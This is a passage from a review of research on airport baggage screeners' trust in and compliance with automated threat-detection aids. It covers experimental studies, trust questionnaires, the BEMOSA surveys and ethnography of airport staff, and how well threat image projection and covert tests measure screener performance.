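The harm from a wrong frame may also depend on what it surrounds. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Some cues are more equal than others* (2020), gave 120 psychology students an aid that framed suspected guns and knives in greyscale images of bags. The false alarms marked objects shaped like weapons for half the students and objects that looked nothing like weapons for the other half. The aid was right on either 72% or 91% of images.

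Students who saw plausible false alarms did worse (d′ = 2.14) than those who saw implausible ones (d′ = 2.57). The aid's accuracy made less difference, with a d′ of 2.23 for the less accurate aid and 2.48 for the more accurate one. In a pilot study, 38 people rated how likely each marked object was to be a weapon on a scale from 0 to 1, and even the plausible objects averaged only 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the implausible ones.

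The students complied more often when false alarms were plausible (79% against 70%), and here they also made worse decisions. Their average d′ and response bias imply that they rejected about 19% of harmless bags when false alarms were plausible and 7% when they were not. They found roughly 90% of the weapons in the first case and 87% in the second. Most of the extra compliance therefore seems to have come from accepting false alarms.

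Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that as software gets better at recognising weapons, the objects it still mistakes for weapons should look more like them, and screeners will find those false alarms harder to dismiss. But there should also be fewer false alarms, so screeners may still be better off. The problem is likely to be greater with APIDS, which respond to shape, than with explosives aids, which respond to material.

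Explaining the aid's weaknesses did not help. Half the students read that the software could mistake a harmless object for a similar-looking weapon, but they detected weapons no better than the other half and took longer to respond when one was present. *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* (Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi, 2025) similarly found that screeners given detailed information about an APIDS were no better at explaining its correct and incorrect suggestions than screeners given basic information. Practice with examples of the software's mistakes might work better than information alone.

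Trained screeners may be better than students at dismissing an object that resembles a weapon. Chavaillaz and colleagues did not test miscues, so it remains unknown whether a plausible object inside the frame makes people more likely to miss a real weapon outside it.

### What eye tracking could add

Recording where screeners look would help to explain the missed knives. *Using eye movements to understand how security screeners search for threats* reviews research on what guides attention during a search and on whether people identify a target once they look at it. Screeners need to search more of the image if a miscue keeps them from ever looking at the knife, but they need to get better at recognising knives if they look at it and still clear the bag.

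In June 2025, CASRA announced that it had run an eye-tracking experiment on APIDS. The experiment measured, among other things, how long screeners looked at threats with and without the software. CASRA promised to share its findings after the analysis, but no results appear to be public, and its publication list includes no paper on the experiment. CASRA did not mention miscues in the announcement, so the results may not explain the missed knives.

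## Questionnaires compared with behaviour

A trust questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no simulator, so an airport could give one to every screener. The scores would be useful if they identified screeners who dismiss true alarms or who search less carefully when the aid flags nothing. Several researchers have given the same people a questionnaire and a simulated screening task, so their data can be used to check whether the scores predict such behaviour.

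### Screeners and students with the same aid

Chavaillaz and colleagues asked 30 certified screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives in 265 greyscale images, half of which contained one. They excluded one student who performed very poorly, which left 15 screeners and 15 students with an aid, and the same numbers without one. The aid raised an alarm on every image with a weapon, but it also gave false alarms and miscues, and was right on 75% of images. Participants who had the aid could choose at any time between a frame around the suspected object, a frame around the whole bag, and no help. They knew that the aid sometimes failed, but did not know in what ways.

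| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid | Students, no aid | Students, aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Weapons correctly located | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Self-confidence (1–10) | 7.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Reported trust (1–7) | – | 4.27 | – | 3.95 |
| Compliance | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Reliance | – | 96% | – | 88% |

In a study by Chavaillaz and colleagues, a decision aid helped students but left screeners' sensitivity almost unchanged. The two groups reported similar trust in the aid, but the screeners agreed with it more, both when it raised an alarm and when it didn't. The researchers had expected the screeners to agree with it less. Lee and Moray's finding that operators weigh trust against self-confidence also suggested that the screeners would overrule the aid more often, because they were much more confident in their own ability.

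The students who trusted the aid more also complied with it more (r = .56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among the screeners, the correlation between trust and compliance was −.06. Trust was not related to reliance in either group.

### How little twelve people can show

The samples are too small to conclude from these results that trust guides novices but not experts. Three of the 15 screeners with the aid never switched it on, so the correlation for screeners comes from the other 12. Refusing all help may itself be a sign of distrust, so leaving those three out may have removed some of the behaviour that trust could have predicted.

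The usual way to find the uncertainty in a correlation is to convert it to a scale on which its errors follow a normal curve:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

With 12 people, the standard error of z is 1 ÷ √9, or 0.33, so the 95% interval extends 0.65 either side of z. Converted back to a correlation, the interval runs from −.61 to .53, so the screeners' true correlation could be strongly negative, zero or nearly as high as the one observed in students. Even the students' r of .56 would have fallen just short of statistical significance in a sample of 12.

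The students' interval is also wide, from .07 to .83. A direct test of the difference between the two groups gives a p-value of about .12, so chance could easily explain the difference. The experiment provides some evidence that trust and compliance are related in students, but almost none about whether they are related in screeners.

### Two larger groups of screeners

The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues is more informative because 59 screeners who had used the explosives aid completed the same 12-item checklist. None of the correlations was significant. The intervals below use the formula above.

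| Measure of behaviour | People | Correlation with trust | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, students (2019) | 15 | .56 | .07 to .83 |
| Compliance, screeners (2019) | 12 | −.06 | −.61 to .53 |
| Compliance, screeners (2022) | 59 | −.11 | −.36 to .15 |
| True alarms followed (2022) | 59 | −.22 | −.45 to .04 |
| Reliance, screeners (2022) | 59 | .14 | −.12 to .38 |
| Unmarked explosives missed (2022) | 59 | .20 | −.06 to .43 |

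For overall compliance, the upper limit of .15 rules out a link as strong as the one in students, at least for this task. If anything, screeners who trusted the aid more followed slightly fewer of its true alarms and missed slightly more of the explosives it had left unmarked. Both tendencies could be due to chance, but together they would fit screeners who reject fewer bags of every kind, which has little to do with following an aid.

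This pattern could also come from combining two groups. Huegli and colleagues calculated the correlations across both groups, one of which had harder images, complied less and relied more. If that group also trusted the aid more, perhaps because it noticed fewer mistakes, the combined correlations would have the same signs even if trust and behaviour were unrelated within each group. Separate correlations for the two groups would show whether this explains the pattern.

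Imprecise measurement also weakens observed correlations. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(consistency of the questionnaire × consistency of the behavioural measure), where a consistency of 1 means that repeating the measurement would rank people identically. Each screener saw only four unmarked explosives, so one lucky guess changed their miss rate by 25 percentage points. With hypothetical consistencies of 0.9 for the questionnaire and 0.4 for the behavioural measure, a true correlation of .50 would appear as .30. Even with imprecision of that size, the questionnaire would be a poor predictor of overall compliance, since the upper limit of .15 would correspond to a true correlation of only .25.

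In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, trust apparently did not depend on the kind of mistake the aid made. Average trust was 2.86 out of 7 in the false-alarms-only group, 3.02 in the miscues-only group and 3.04 in the mixed-errors group. The trust scores therefore did not reflect the groups' differences in finding knives and in complying with wrong alarms, although with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a half-point difference in trust.

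These scores were also more than a point lower than the 2019 screeners' scores. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners judged the aid mainly by whether it detected explosives. The aid missed a quarter of them, while the screeners found at least 90%, so they often saw it miss explosives they had spotted. The 2019 aid never missed a weapon. This fits the earlier finding that people lose trust in an aid that misses targets they find easy, but the two experiments also differed in the screeners, the targets and the type of aid, any of which could have affected trust.

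A single trust score can also hide differences between opinions that Zhou's questionnaire measured separately. Students with the 70%-accurate aid gave the lowest faith score to the format that hid "safe" images, although they found its instructions easy to follow. The difference in faith scores was not significant.

### Results from other kinds of work

Trust and behaviour are often weakly linked outside security too. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated people's trust in automation with their dependence on it, and found the average correlation to be "quite low". In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the aid became more accurate for one group and less accurate for the other. Dependence on the aid rose in the first group and fell in the second, but reported trust did not change.

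Some studies do find a clear link between reported trust and behaviour. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, trust correlated with compliance at .59 in one group and .67 in the other when an aid gave advice on safe manoeuvres. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, trust correlated at .43 with following the AI's advice, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. People with lower trust were also more likely to use the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

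Trust might therefore affect how thoroughly people check advice, even when it has little effect on their final answer. For example, a distrustful screener who examines every frame closely and a trusting one who only glances at each could both correctly report the same obvious gun. Their compliance would be identical, and only a record of where and how long they looked would show that they had checked differently.

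### Why trust and compliance may diverge

Chavaillaz and colleagues propose that experts use an aid to confirm a view they have already formed, while novices use it to form one. This would explain why the aid improved sensitivity, and trust predicted compliance, only among the students, but the researchers did not ask participants how they had used the aid. They also note that more experienced screeners tended to trust the aid more, but with 15 people that correlation of .27 could easily be due to chance.

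The screeners' own answers suggest that they did more than confirm. Chavaillaz and colleagues report a measure of response bias, c, which is zero when a person leans towards neither answer and positive when the person leans towards "no threat". Together with d′ it gives the approximate hit and false-alarm rates:

z(hit rate) = d′ ÷ 2 − c

z(false-alarm rate) = −d′ ÷ 2 − c

For screeners, c was 0.43 without the aid and 0.17 with it, so their hit rate rose from about 76% to 84% and their false-alarm rate from about 6% to 9%. Chavaillaz and colleagues describe the shift as producing fewer threat reports, but a lower c means more of them. The screeners evidently accepted weaker evidence when the aid raised an alarm. If they had only used the aid to confirm their own opinions, they would have given the same answers without it.

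The operator's own skill explains more of the results. Compliance can arise without any use of the aid, and the unaided groups make it possible to estimate how much of it did here. If the aid's mistakes were half false alarms and half miscues, about 80% of the alarmed images contained a weapon. Since the aid never missed a weapon, every unalarmed image was harmless. People who ignored the aid and performed like the unaided groups would then have produced these figures:

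| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance expected without using the aid | 62% | 41% |
| Observed compliance | 76% | 58% |
| Reliance expected without using the aid | 94% | 89% |
| Observed reliance | 96% | 88% |

The difference in skill alone would produce a compliance gap of about 22 points between the groups, slightly more than the observed 18. The aid seems to have added around 15 points in both groups, so screeners and students who reported similar trust also gave the alarms similar extra weight. Skill therefore largely explains why their compliance differed despite similar trust. The estimate is rough because it compares different people and assumes that everyone in a group performed at that group's average.

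It also casts doubt on the idea that screeners had calibrated their trust. Chavaillaz and colleagues infer that experts are better at judging how reliable an aid is, because the screeners' compliance of 76% nearly matched the aid's 75% accuracy and their reliance of 96% was close to the 100% accuracy of its "no target" messages. But the screeners' skill alone would have produced 94% reliance. Nobody had told the students that the "no target" messages were always right, and they gained nothing from them, since they cleared almost exactly as many unalarmed bags as unaided students would have.

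Skill may also hide a link between trust and behaviour among experts. When people can usually recognise a gun for themselves, their compliance varies mostly with how well they read images, and trust can affect only the doubtful cases. People who find the images harder to judge must decide more often whether to believe the aid, so trust should predict their compliance better, as it did for the students. The 2022 results don't fit this explanation well, because the images were harder and the screeners missed many explosives, yet trust still didn't predict what they did.

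The questionnaire may be too general, because it asks about "the system" as a whole. A screener who distrusts the alarms but trusts the system when it gives no alarm has to combine both opinions in one score, which can't predict two behaviours that move in different directions. Trust questionnaires also aren't interchangeable. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, found a proliferation of concepts and questionnaires "with highly variable validation". But general questions did predict compliance in the studies of manoeuvres and fact-checking, so generality alone can't explain why they fail with screeners.

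The evidence suggests that skill explains the difference between screeners and students. It doesn't show why trust failed to predict the screeners' behaviour in 2022, though the use of a general questionnaire and the mixing of two groups are both plausible reasons. Whatever the reason, an airport can't rely on a low trust score to identify a screener who dismisses true alarms, and the same caution applies to opinion surveys of a whole workforce.

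### Changing trust with information and explanations

If trust scores are poor predictors of behaviour, raising them may not improve it. Staufer and colleagues randomly gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about an APIDS. The detailed information improved scores on a knowledge test, but it did not improve the screeners' explanations of the software's suggestions. Those explanations tested their mental models, or working understanding of what the software does and why. Average trust did not rise either.

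Among screeners who received the detailed information, those with a greater affinity for technology trusted the APIDS more. Staufer and colleagues suggest that detail may raise trust in people who like working with technology and lower it in those who don't. That would explain why average trust didn't change, but a correlation within one group of about 16 people can't establish it. People who like technology might trust such software more whatever they have read. Evidence for the explanation would have to show that affinity mattered more after detailed information than after basic information. The experiment measured knowledge, explanations and trust, so it leaves open whether either version would change decisions about bags.

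Background information had a clearer effect in Madhavan's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, in which novices acted as luggage screeners. According to sachiniw's summary in *AI-assisted airport luggage screening*, one group learned how the aid worked and that it was too new to have an established reputation, while the other learned nothing. The informed group trusted and used the aid better. Those participants also received feedback after every image, so they could test what they had read against the aid's performance. Staufer and colleagues likewise recommend practice with the software.

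Explaining individual recommendations can raise trust without changing behaviour. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7 when the aid explained its recommendations and 5.03 when it did not. They followed 88% of recommendations with an explanation and 86% without one, a difference that was not significant. When the aid was wrong, people followed it 71% of the time, and explanations made no difference to this rate.

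Explanations can also change behaviour while trust stays the same. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested explanations for alerts about cyberattacks on drones. Their title refers to operators, but the 57 participants needed only experience with AI or machine learning. Each judged 20 alerts, and the detection system was right on 14 of them. One group saw only the system's verdict. A second could also consult a dashboard of charts explaining the verdict, and a third could ask a chatbot questions, which it answered using the same underlying explanations.

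| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Trust was almost the same with the dashboard (4.20) and the chatbot (4.23). Both made people more accurate, but accepting every verdict would have given 70% accuracy, about the same as the chatbot group achieved. If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the averages imply that both groups with explanations accepted about 13 of the 14 correct verdicts, compared with 10.6 in the group without. Of the six wrong verdicts, the chatbot group accepted about 4.8 and the other two groups about 4.2.

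Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fluent answers made the system's mistakes easier to accept. That is plausible, but with 19 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap between 29% and 11% could be chance. The fall from 57% to 11% is much harder to explain by chance, and it is a reason for caution about adding written explanations to APIDS alarms. However, screeners can check a framed object by looking at it, whereas these participants had to interpret network data.

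### What a better measure needs

Nguyen and colleagues could detect this change because they recorded each person's judgement before and after the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They argue that trust ratings can't measure this, and that overall agreement can't either, because it includes answers that the person and the AI reached independently.

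Twenty of the 22 studies asked participants for an answer before they saw the AI's advice and another afterwards. This lets researchers calculate two rates from the cases where the person and the AI at first disagree. Relative AI reliance is the share of people's initial mistakes that they correct when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of their initially correct answers that they keep when the AI is wrong.

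Suppose two screeners each judge 200 images and at first disagree with the aid on 40 of them. The aid is right on 25 of those and the screener on 15. Each screener then changes 23 answers:

| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial mistakes corrected | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 56% |
| Correct answers kept | 12 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 40% |
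| Final answers that agree with the aid | 183 | 183 |

Screeners A and B agree with the aid equally often, but A is right on 12 more images than B, who changes answers almost at random. Their compliance and reliance could still be identical, and so could their trust scores.

In baggage screening, researchers should report relative self-reliance separately for harmless bags and threats. When threats are rare, nearly all of an aid's mistakes are false alarms, so the combined rate mostly reflects how screeners respond to false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 bags, the aid gave 96 false alarms and missed eight explosives. Suppose a screener initially judges 86 of those harmless bags and five of those explosives correctly, then keeps all 86 correct answers but clears all five explosives because the aid has marked nothing. Relative self-reliance is still 95%.

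The two rates also leave out cases in which the screener and the aid make the same mistake. If a screener misses a threat in a bag and then learns that the aid found nothing either, there is no disagreement to resolve. Many omission errors would take this form in such an experiment, so researchers would need to count them as well.

Asking screeners for an answer before they see the aid's advice also changes the task. At a checkpoint, the aid's frame appears with the image and may draw screeners' eyes away from a knife or lead them to stop searching early. Screeners who have already searched the whole image without the aid are partly protected from both effects. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* raises the possibility that answering first also alters how people see the advice, because they compare it with their own performance. Alternatively, screeners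 can judge matched sets of images in separate sessions, with and without the aid, which provides an unaided baseline and keeps the aided task realistic.

A questionnaire could still be useful alongside such a test if screeners answered separate questions about alarms and unmarked bags, and did so several times as they gained experience. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops over time. They also found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, so these measures have hardly been tested on people who, like certified screeners, are often right before the aid gives any advice.

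## Surveys and ethnography among airport staff

A screener in a simulator works alone with no passengers waiting, but at an airport, colleagues, managers and passengers can all influence what happens after an alarm. A European project called BEMOSA (Behaviour Modelling for Security in Airports) studied these influences by questioning airport staff and watching them at work.

### The BEMOSA project

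BEMOSA, an EU-funded project with 11 partners, ran from September 2009 to November 2012, according to *Airport security decision making study*, a summary from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Alan Kirschenbaum of the Technion in Haifa coordinated the project. The researchers worked at eight large, medium and small airports across Europe. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* lists 518 completed questionnaires, more than 700 written accounts of observed behaviour, close to 700 interviews and 300 passenger questionnaires. The researchers also questioned a panel repeatedly to look for changes over time.

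BEMOSA studied workers across the whole airport, including control tower staff and shop workers, so many respondents had probably never inspected an X-ray image. Most of the security problems staff described had little to do with baggage aids. BEMOSA's *Drunk passengers more threat to airport security than terrorism* (2012) names drunken passengers as the most serious threat to everyday operations. Of 369 incidents staff recounted, 131 involved prohibited articles such as knives, guns and ammunition, and 90 involved unruly people. The project's 2012 posts report about 360 interviews, roughly half the figure in the final report.

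### How many staff trusted the technology

The project published its first figures on 15 April 2011, in BEMOSA's *Research Shows Airport Workers Don't Trust Air Terminals Security Technologies* (2011):

| | Airport employees | Security workers |
|---|---|---|
| Put "complete trust" in security technologies | 53.1% | 63% |
| Alerted others when they saw something suspicious | 23.6% | 58% |
| Had never raised the alarm or called a security code | 54.3% | 40% |

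Michele Mariani, the project's scientific manager, said at the time that these results were not final, and the press release gives no sample size. If all 518 questionnaires had come from a random sample of staff, the margin of error on the 53.1% would be about four percentage points. But the questionnaires came from eight airports, and people at the same airport may answer alike, which would make the estimate less precise. Even a weak correlation between colleagues' answers (an intraclass correlation of 0.05) would roughly double the margin, to nine points.

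The release's headline is misleading, because more than half of each group claimed complete trust, and those who didn't may still have trusted the equipment a great deal. Complete trust isn't a sensible goal for an aid that misses one explosive in seven, so the 63% of security workers who claimed it may be more of a concern than the 37% who didn't.

Later accounts from the project made the distrust sound greater. Kirschenbaum (2011), in *Why passengers and security personal don’t trust technology?*, compared the share of security staff who distrusted their equipment with the 23% of people in an American poll who would refuse a body scan. In a July 2012 post on the BEMOSA blog, Kirschenbaum claimed that most baggage staff did not trust the technology. This claim is hard to reconcile with the published figures, even if anything less than complete trust counts as distrust.

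The figures on raising the alarm concern staff who had never called for help or declared an emergency, and do not measure how staff respond to a machine's alarms. In June 2011, Kirschenbaum reported that 75% of respondents had never encountered a real security threat, so many may never have had a reason to raise the alarm.

In the same survey, 65% of respondents believed that most threats were false alarms. This belief is closer to the expectation behind the cry-wolf effect, but it covers every kind of incident, including unattended bags. It is also correct where real threats are very rare, and it does not show that anyone had stopped examining alarms.

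### Two kinds of trust and the security rules

In *Trusting technology*, Kirschenbaum, Mariani and colleagues (2012) used the survey at the eight airports to study trust and compliance with security rules. They found that whether staff followed the rules was related both to their trust in the technology itself and to their trust in it as a means of catching offenders.

According to the project's final report, staff who put "complete trust" in security technology tended to follow rules and protocols, while those who considered it "the best means to catch offenders" tended to follow them less and bend them more. One possible explanation is that the second group cared more about the result than the procedure. Kirschenbaum wrote in June 2012 that staff who gave passengers' security and safety a high priority tended to bend the rules, which would fit this explanation.

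However, Kirschenbaum described the second relationship the opposite way in an October 2012 post on the BEMOSA blog. According to the post, staff who saw technology as the best way to catch "bad guys" followed the rules, while those who saw it as one option among many bent them. The final report is probably the better guide because it is more formal and distinguishes the paper's two kinds of trust. Still, the second relationship is too uncertain to base a policy on.

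Following the rules is also different from complying with an aid. A screener who dismisses an alarm breaks a rule when the decision is automated. But when screeners resolve alarms on screen, someone who distrusts the aid and dismisses nearly every alarm could still be following the rules. The survey did not separate these cases.

It also cannot show that trust made anyone follow the rules. Kirschenbaum and colleagues found that the decisions of each trusting group tended to reflect its commitment to the organisation's guidelines and the organisation's attitude to security. Commitment might therefore explain both answers. An invented example shows how trust and rule-following can be clearly related even when trust has no effect. Suppose half the staff are committed to the organisation, and 80% of them claim complete trust and 80% say they follow the rules. Among the other half, 40% claim complete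 trust and 50% say they follow the rules. If trust makes no difference to rule-following within either half, 70% of all staff with complete trust will still say they follow the rules, compared with 57.5% of the rest.

Both answers also came from the same people, and someone who wants to look like a good employee may overstate both. This may partly explain why the BEMOSA survey, which relied on self-reports, found a relationship, while trust questionnaires given after simulator tests failed to predict the screeners' recorded decisions.

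In the June 2011 figures, 35% of respondents said they would bend the rules if the situation called for it, 40% said they would break protocol to get the job done, and 20% said they would act against orders. Since admitting this carries some risk, the true shares may be higher. The figures cover only what people were prepared to do, so they don't show how often anyone did it.

### Colleagues and judgement on the spot

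Observation avoids some of the problems of self-report. For *Airport security*, Kirschenbaum, Mariani and colleagues (2012) watched employees from many departments and occupations at several major European airports. They wrote up their notes as more than 700 short descriptive stories and looked for patterns. Formal rules and informal relationships both influenced security decisions, and staff sometimes departed from the rules to suit local circumstances.

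The project's researchers broke such decisions into stages: something triggers a concern, the employee decides what to do and looks for information to confirm the decision, and the action has consequences. In a simulator, an alarm may be the trigger and a click may be the decision, but the screener cannot ask anyone else for information.

About three quarters of respondents said they sought co-workers' opinions before acting, according to Security Management's *Study* (2011), a trade report based on an advance copy of the results. A colleague's advice could therefore affect how a screener responds to an alarm as much as the screener's own trust in the aid does.

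Consulting colleagues seems to encourage staff to follow the rules. Kirschenbaum, Lubasz and colleagues (2012), in *Employees Compliance to Security Regulations*, found that groups were more likely than individuals to make decisions that followed the rules, and they recommend that managers support consultation. The comparison was not an experiment, so the difference could arise because staff consult each other more when a problem is serious or a supervisor is nearby. The final report also links informal information networks with less rule-following, so colleagues may pass on shortcuts as well as good advice.

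A group of screeners can follow the rules and still misjudge a bag. If a screener calls a colleague over to look at "another false alarm", the colleague hears a verdict before seeing the image. Two screeners who both have a low opinion of an aid may confirm each other's mistake. The project did not record whether consulting a colleague made decisions about X-ray images more accurate.

Kirschenbaum, Rapaport and colleagues (2012), in *Security profiling of airport employees*, distinguish three types of staff: adaptive employees, who bend rules to fit the situation; social employees, who depend on co-workers; and "compliant bureaucratic" employees, who follow the rules. Adaptive employees might judge a new decision aid by its results, social employees by what their colleagues think of it, and compliant employees by what the procedure requires. This is only a prediction, since the researchers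 did not compare how the three types respond to alarms.

At a meeting in January 2012, Coen van Gulijk of Delft University of Technology said that security staff often double-checked bags or items on their own initiative when their instruments had raised no alarm. BEMOSA (2012), which reported the talk, added that staff relied to some extent on gut feeling. Staff who make such checks are not complacent about the lack of an alarm, and they could catch some of the threats that an aid misses. But van Gulijk's account does not give the share of bags without alarms that staff checked, and it is unclear whether they chose the right ones.

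Some behaviour that looks like distrust of a machine has other causes. In May 2011, Kirschenbaum described an airport where screeners could hardly see their screens when the afternoon sun shone on them. Other staff had one of the most modern screening devices but often went back to an older one at peak hours because its conveyor belt was faster. A researcher with only usage records would see staff neglecting the better machine, and would have to interview them to learn that they were trying to keep up with the queue.

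Passengers also put pressure on screeners. *TSA's PreCheck security program fails to deal with the real problem* (Kirschenbaum, 2013) describes passengers negotiating to keep a prohibited item such as an expensive bottle of whisky. In a year-long study at a regional European airport, Kirschenbaum's consultancy found that passengers who negotiated accounted for close to 80% of screening time. Liquids made up 85–90% of the prohibited items that caused delays. A screener who lets a passenger keep a bottle has broken a rule but may have had no doubt about what the machine showed, so it would be a mistake to count such cases as distrust of technology.

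Kirschenbaum also wrote in July 2012 that baggage staff faced an underlying threat of being fired if they raised too many false alarms. The post includes no figures to support this, but staff who believe it have another reason to dismiss alarms.

### Differences between job groups at one airport

*Human factors in layers of defense in airport security*, a paper from Delft by Andriessen, van Gulijk and Ale, reports a smaller survey of about 180 staff and a similar number of passengers at a single airport. The questionnaire was in Latvian and Russian and had only eight questions. Andriessen and van Gulijk also worked on BEMOSA, so the survey is not a fully independent check on that project.

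Staff and passengers had similarly low trust in airport security technology, with answers between "neutral" and "not really". In BEMOSA, by contrast, most security workers claimed complete trust. Different question wording may explain part of the contrast, and the one airport surveyed here may not be typical of BEMOSA's eight. Researchers have no single level of trust among European airport staff to use as a baseline for newer aids.

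The researchers compared 53 security staff, 60 check-in staff and 47 platform workers. The abstract lists trust in technology among the differences found, but the results report no such difference between job groups. The groups differed most clearly in other attitudes. Security and check-in staff believed they knew more about airport security than platform workers did, and check-in staff were more likely than platform workers to consider the airport safe. Security staff felt most responsible for security, and platform workers felt least responsible.

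The groups were so small that the survey would probably have missed a ten-point gap in trust like the one between BEMOSA's security workers and airport employees generally. Andriessen and colleagues suggest that the amount of security training contributes to the differences in responsibility. That is plausible, but security staff are also paid to take that responsibility, and the survey can't separate the effect of training from that of the job. About 90% of the security staff had worked there for five years or less, so their answers may not represent the views of people with long experience of the equipment.

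### Asking staff about AI aids

BEMOSA ended more than 13 years before the European Civil Aviation Conference first listed an APIDS. BEMOSA's questions about "security technologies" could also cover metal detectors and cameras, not just X-ray machines, so the results are weak evidence of how today's screeners regard software that draws a box around a suspected knife.

Recent publications on AI aids contain more advice than evidence from screeners. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025) includes a sample training module for APIDS and explosives detection. The module covers what the software can and cannot detect and warns of complacency and "overreliance on the bounding box". This warning is relevant when the software puts the box in the wrong place, but screeners who dismiss correct alarms need to give the box more weight.

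Holden, Lane and colleagues contacted 16 airports and non-aviation organisations for *AI in Airport Security* (2026), a guidebook for American airports, and nine took part. They also thank law enforcement professionals, cybersecurity specialists and technology vendors for their views. This consultation can show what organisations expect from AI, but it is not a survey of the people who inspect the images. Staufer and colleagues came closer to one in 2025 when they questioned 33 screeners about an APIDS, but those screeners were taking part in an experiment and were not drawing on months of using the software at work.

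Holden and colleagues advise airports to explain openly why they are introducing AI and to address employees' fears that it will replace them. They also want staff to practise with realistic scenarios that show the danger of following a machine too readily. This advice depends on staff believing their managers. In BEMOSA's interviews, nearly 75% of security employees felt that top management ignored their opinions about security, so reassurance from the same managers might do little to change how employees see a new aid.

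## Evidence from equipment and operators in service

Records from a working checkpoint avoid the weaknesses of self-report because they show what screeners do. But nobody opens a bag that a screener has cleared, so most of these records can't show whether the screener was right to clear it.

### What a checkpoint can record

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| TIP responses | Whether a screener found a projected item | How the screener judges harmless bags |
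| Covert tests | Whether staff found a real or simulated item | Too few tests to judge one person |
| Alarm logs | How often screeners dismissed an alarm | Which of the dismissed alarms were true |
| Secondary searches | What was in the bags that screeners stopped | What was in the bags they cleared |
| Direct observation | How screeners reach a decision and whom they ask | Usually, whether the decision was right |

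An alarm log is the closest thing to a record of how much screeners trust an aid in practice, but it is of little use for judging safety. Suppose screeners dismissed 1,860 (90%) of the 2,066 alarms that Aid A gave in the example of 10,000 bags. The 206 alarms they accepted could include all 86 of the explosives that the aid marked, or none of them. Searching those 206 bags would show how many explosives the screeners had stopped, but not how many they had let through.

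Real bombs are too rare for an airport to estimate how many get through by searching a random sample of cleared bags. If 10,000 such searches found no bomb, the 95% upper limit on the share of cleared bags containing one would be about three in 10,000. At an airport that cleared ten million bags a year, that result would be consistent with 3,000 missed bombs a year. Random searches are more useful for common items such as oversized bottles.

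Secondary-search rates are also ambiguous, because they include reports of real prohibited items, which a screener ought to make. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) followed 333 cabin-baggage screeners for seven months. When there was no projected item in the image, some screeners almost never reported a threat, while one did so on 19% of bags. Hofer and Schwaninger attribute the variation to differences in how readily people report a threat, which is plausible over seven months, but their count includes correct reports too.

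### How well TIP measures a screener

With TIP, the airport knows the right answer for every projected item. Whether it can tell one screener from another depends on its reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. In their 2025 study, Buser and colleagues randomly split each screener's TIP events into two halves and correlated the two hit rates. The Spearman–Brown formula then predicts the reliability of a longer record:

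new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original record and k is the new record's length divided by the original's. The formula fitted the airport's data well. In the first half-year, a record of 93 TIP events per screener had a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals, such as ordering extra training, need a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. A reliability of 0.9 required 357 events, nearly four times as many.

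By the eighth half-year, the requirements had doubled to 189 events for 0.7 and 728 for 0.9, and no screener had seen as many as 728. Average hit rates had risen, so the scores were bunched near the top and distinguished less well between screeners. Screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognize the stored images.

Covert tests use real objects, but Buser and colleagues had only about 2.5 tests per screener. Staff found the item in 79% of tests. A screener with that ability would fail at least one of three tests about half the time, so a single failure is weak evidence of poor ability. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation above average had 46% higher odds of passing, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Test difficulty made a larger difference. The odds of passing the most complex tests were about an eighth of those for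 the simplest, so an airport could considerably change its apparent performance by choosing different tests.

Artificial-looking images are a smaller problem than they once seemed. In *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested security officers on a simulated task using TIP images from an international airport. About one image in six contained visible signs of the projection. Threats that aligned poorly with the objects around them were easier to find, but such flaws had only a small effect on detection compared with other features of the image. The flaws were more common when the system projected a threat onto a simple bag or loose items in a tray, so Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using moderately complex bags.

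TIP could also measure how screeners use an aid, if the system recorded whether the aid had marked each projected item. But an aid that analyses the scan before the system adds a projected bomb will miss the bomb, unless the system also adds a frame. Without these frames, the records would contain omission errors but no true alarms for screeners to dismiss. Screeners might also learn from TIP feedback that a missing frame means little, and search more carefully.

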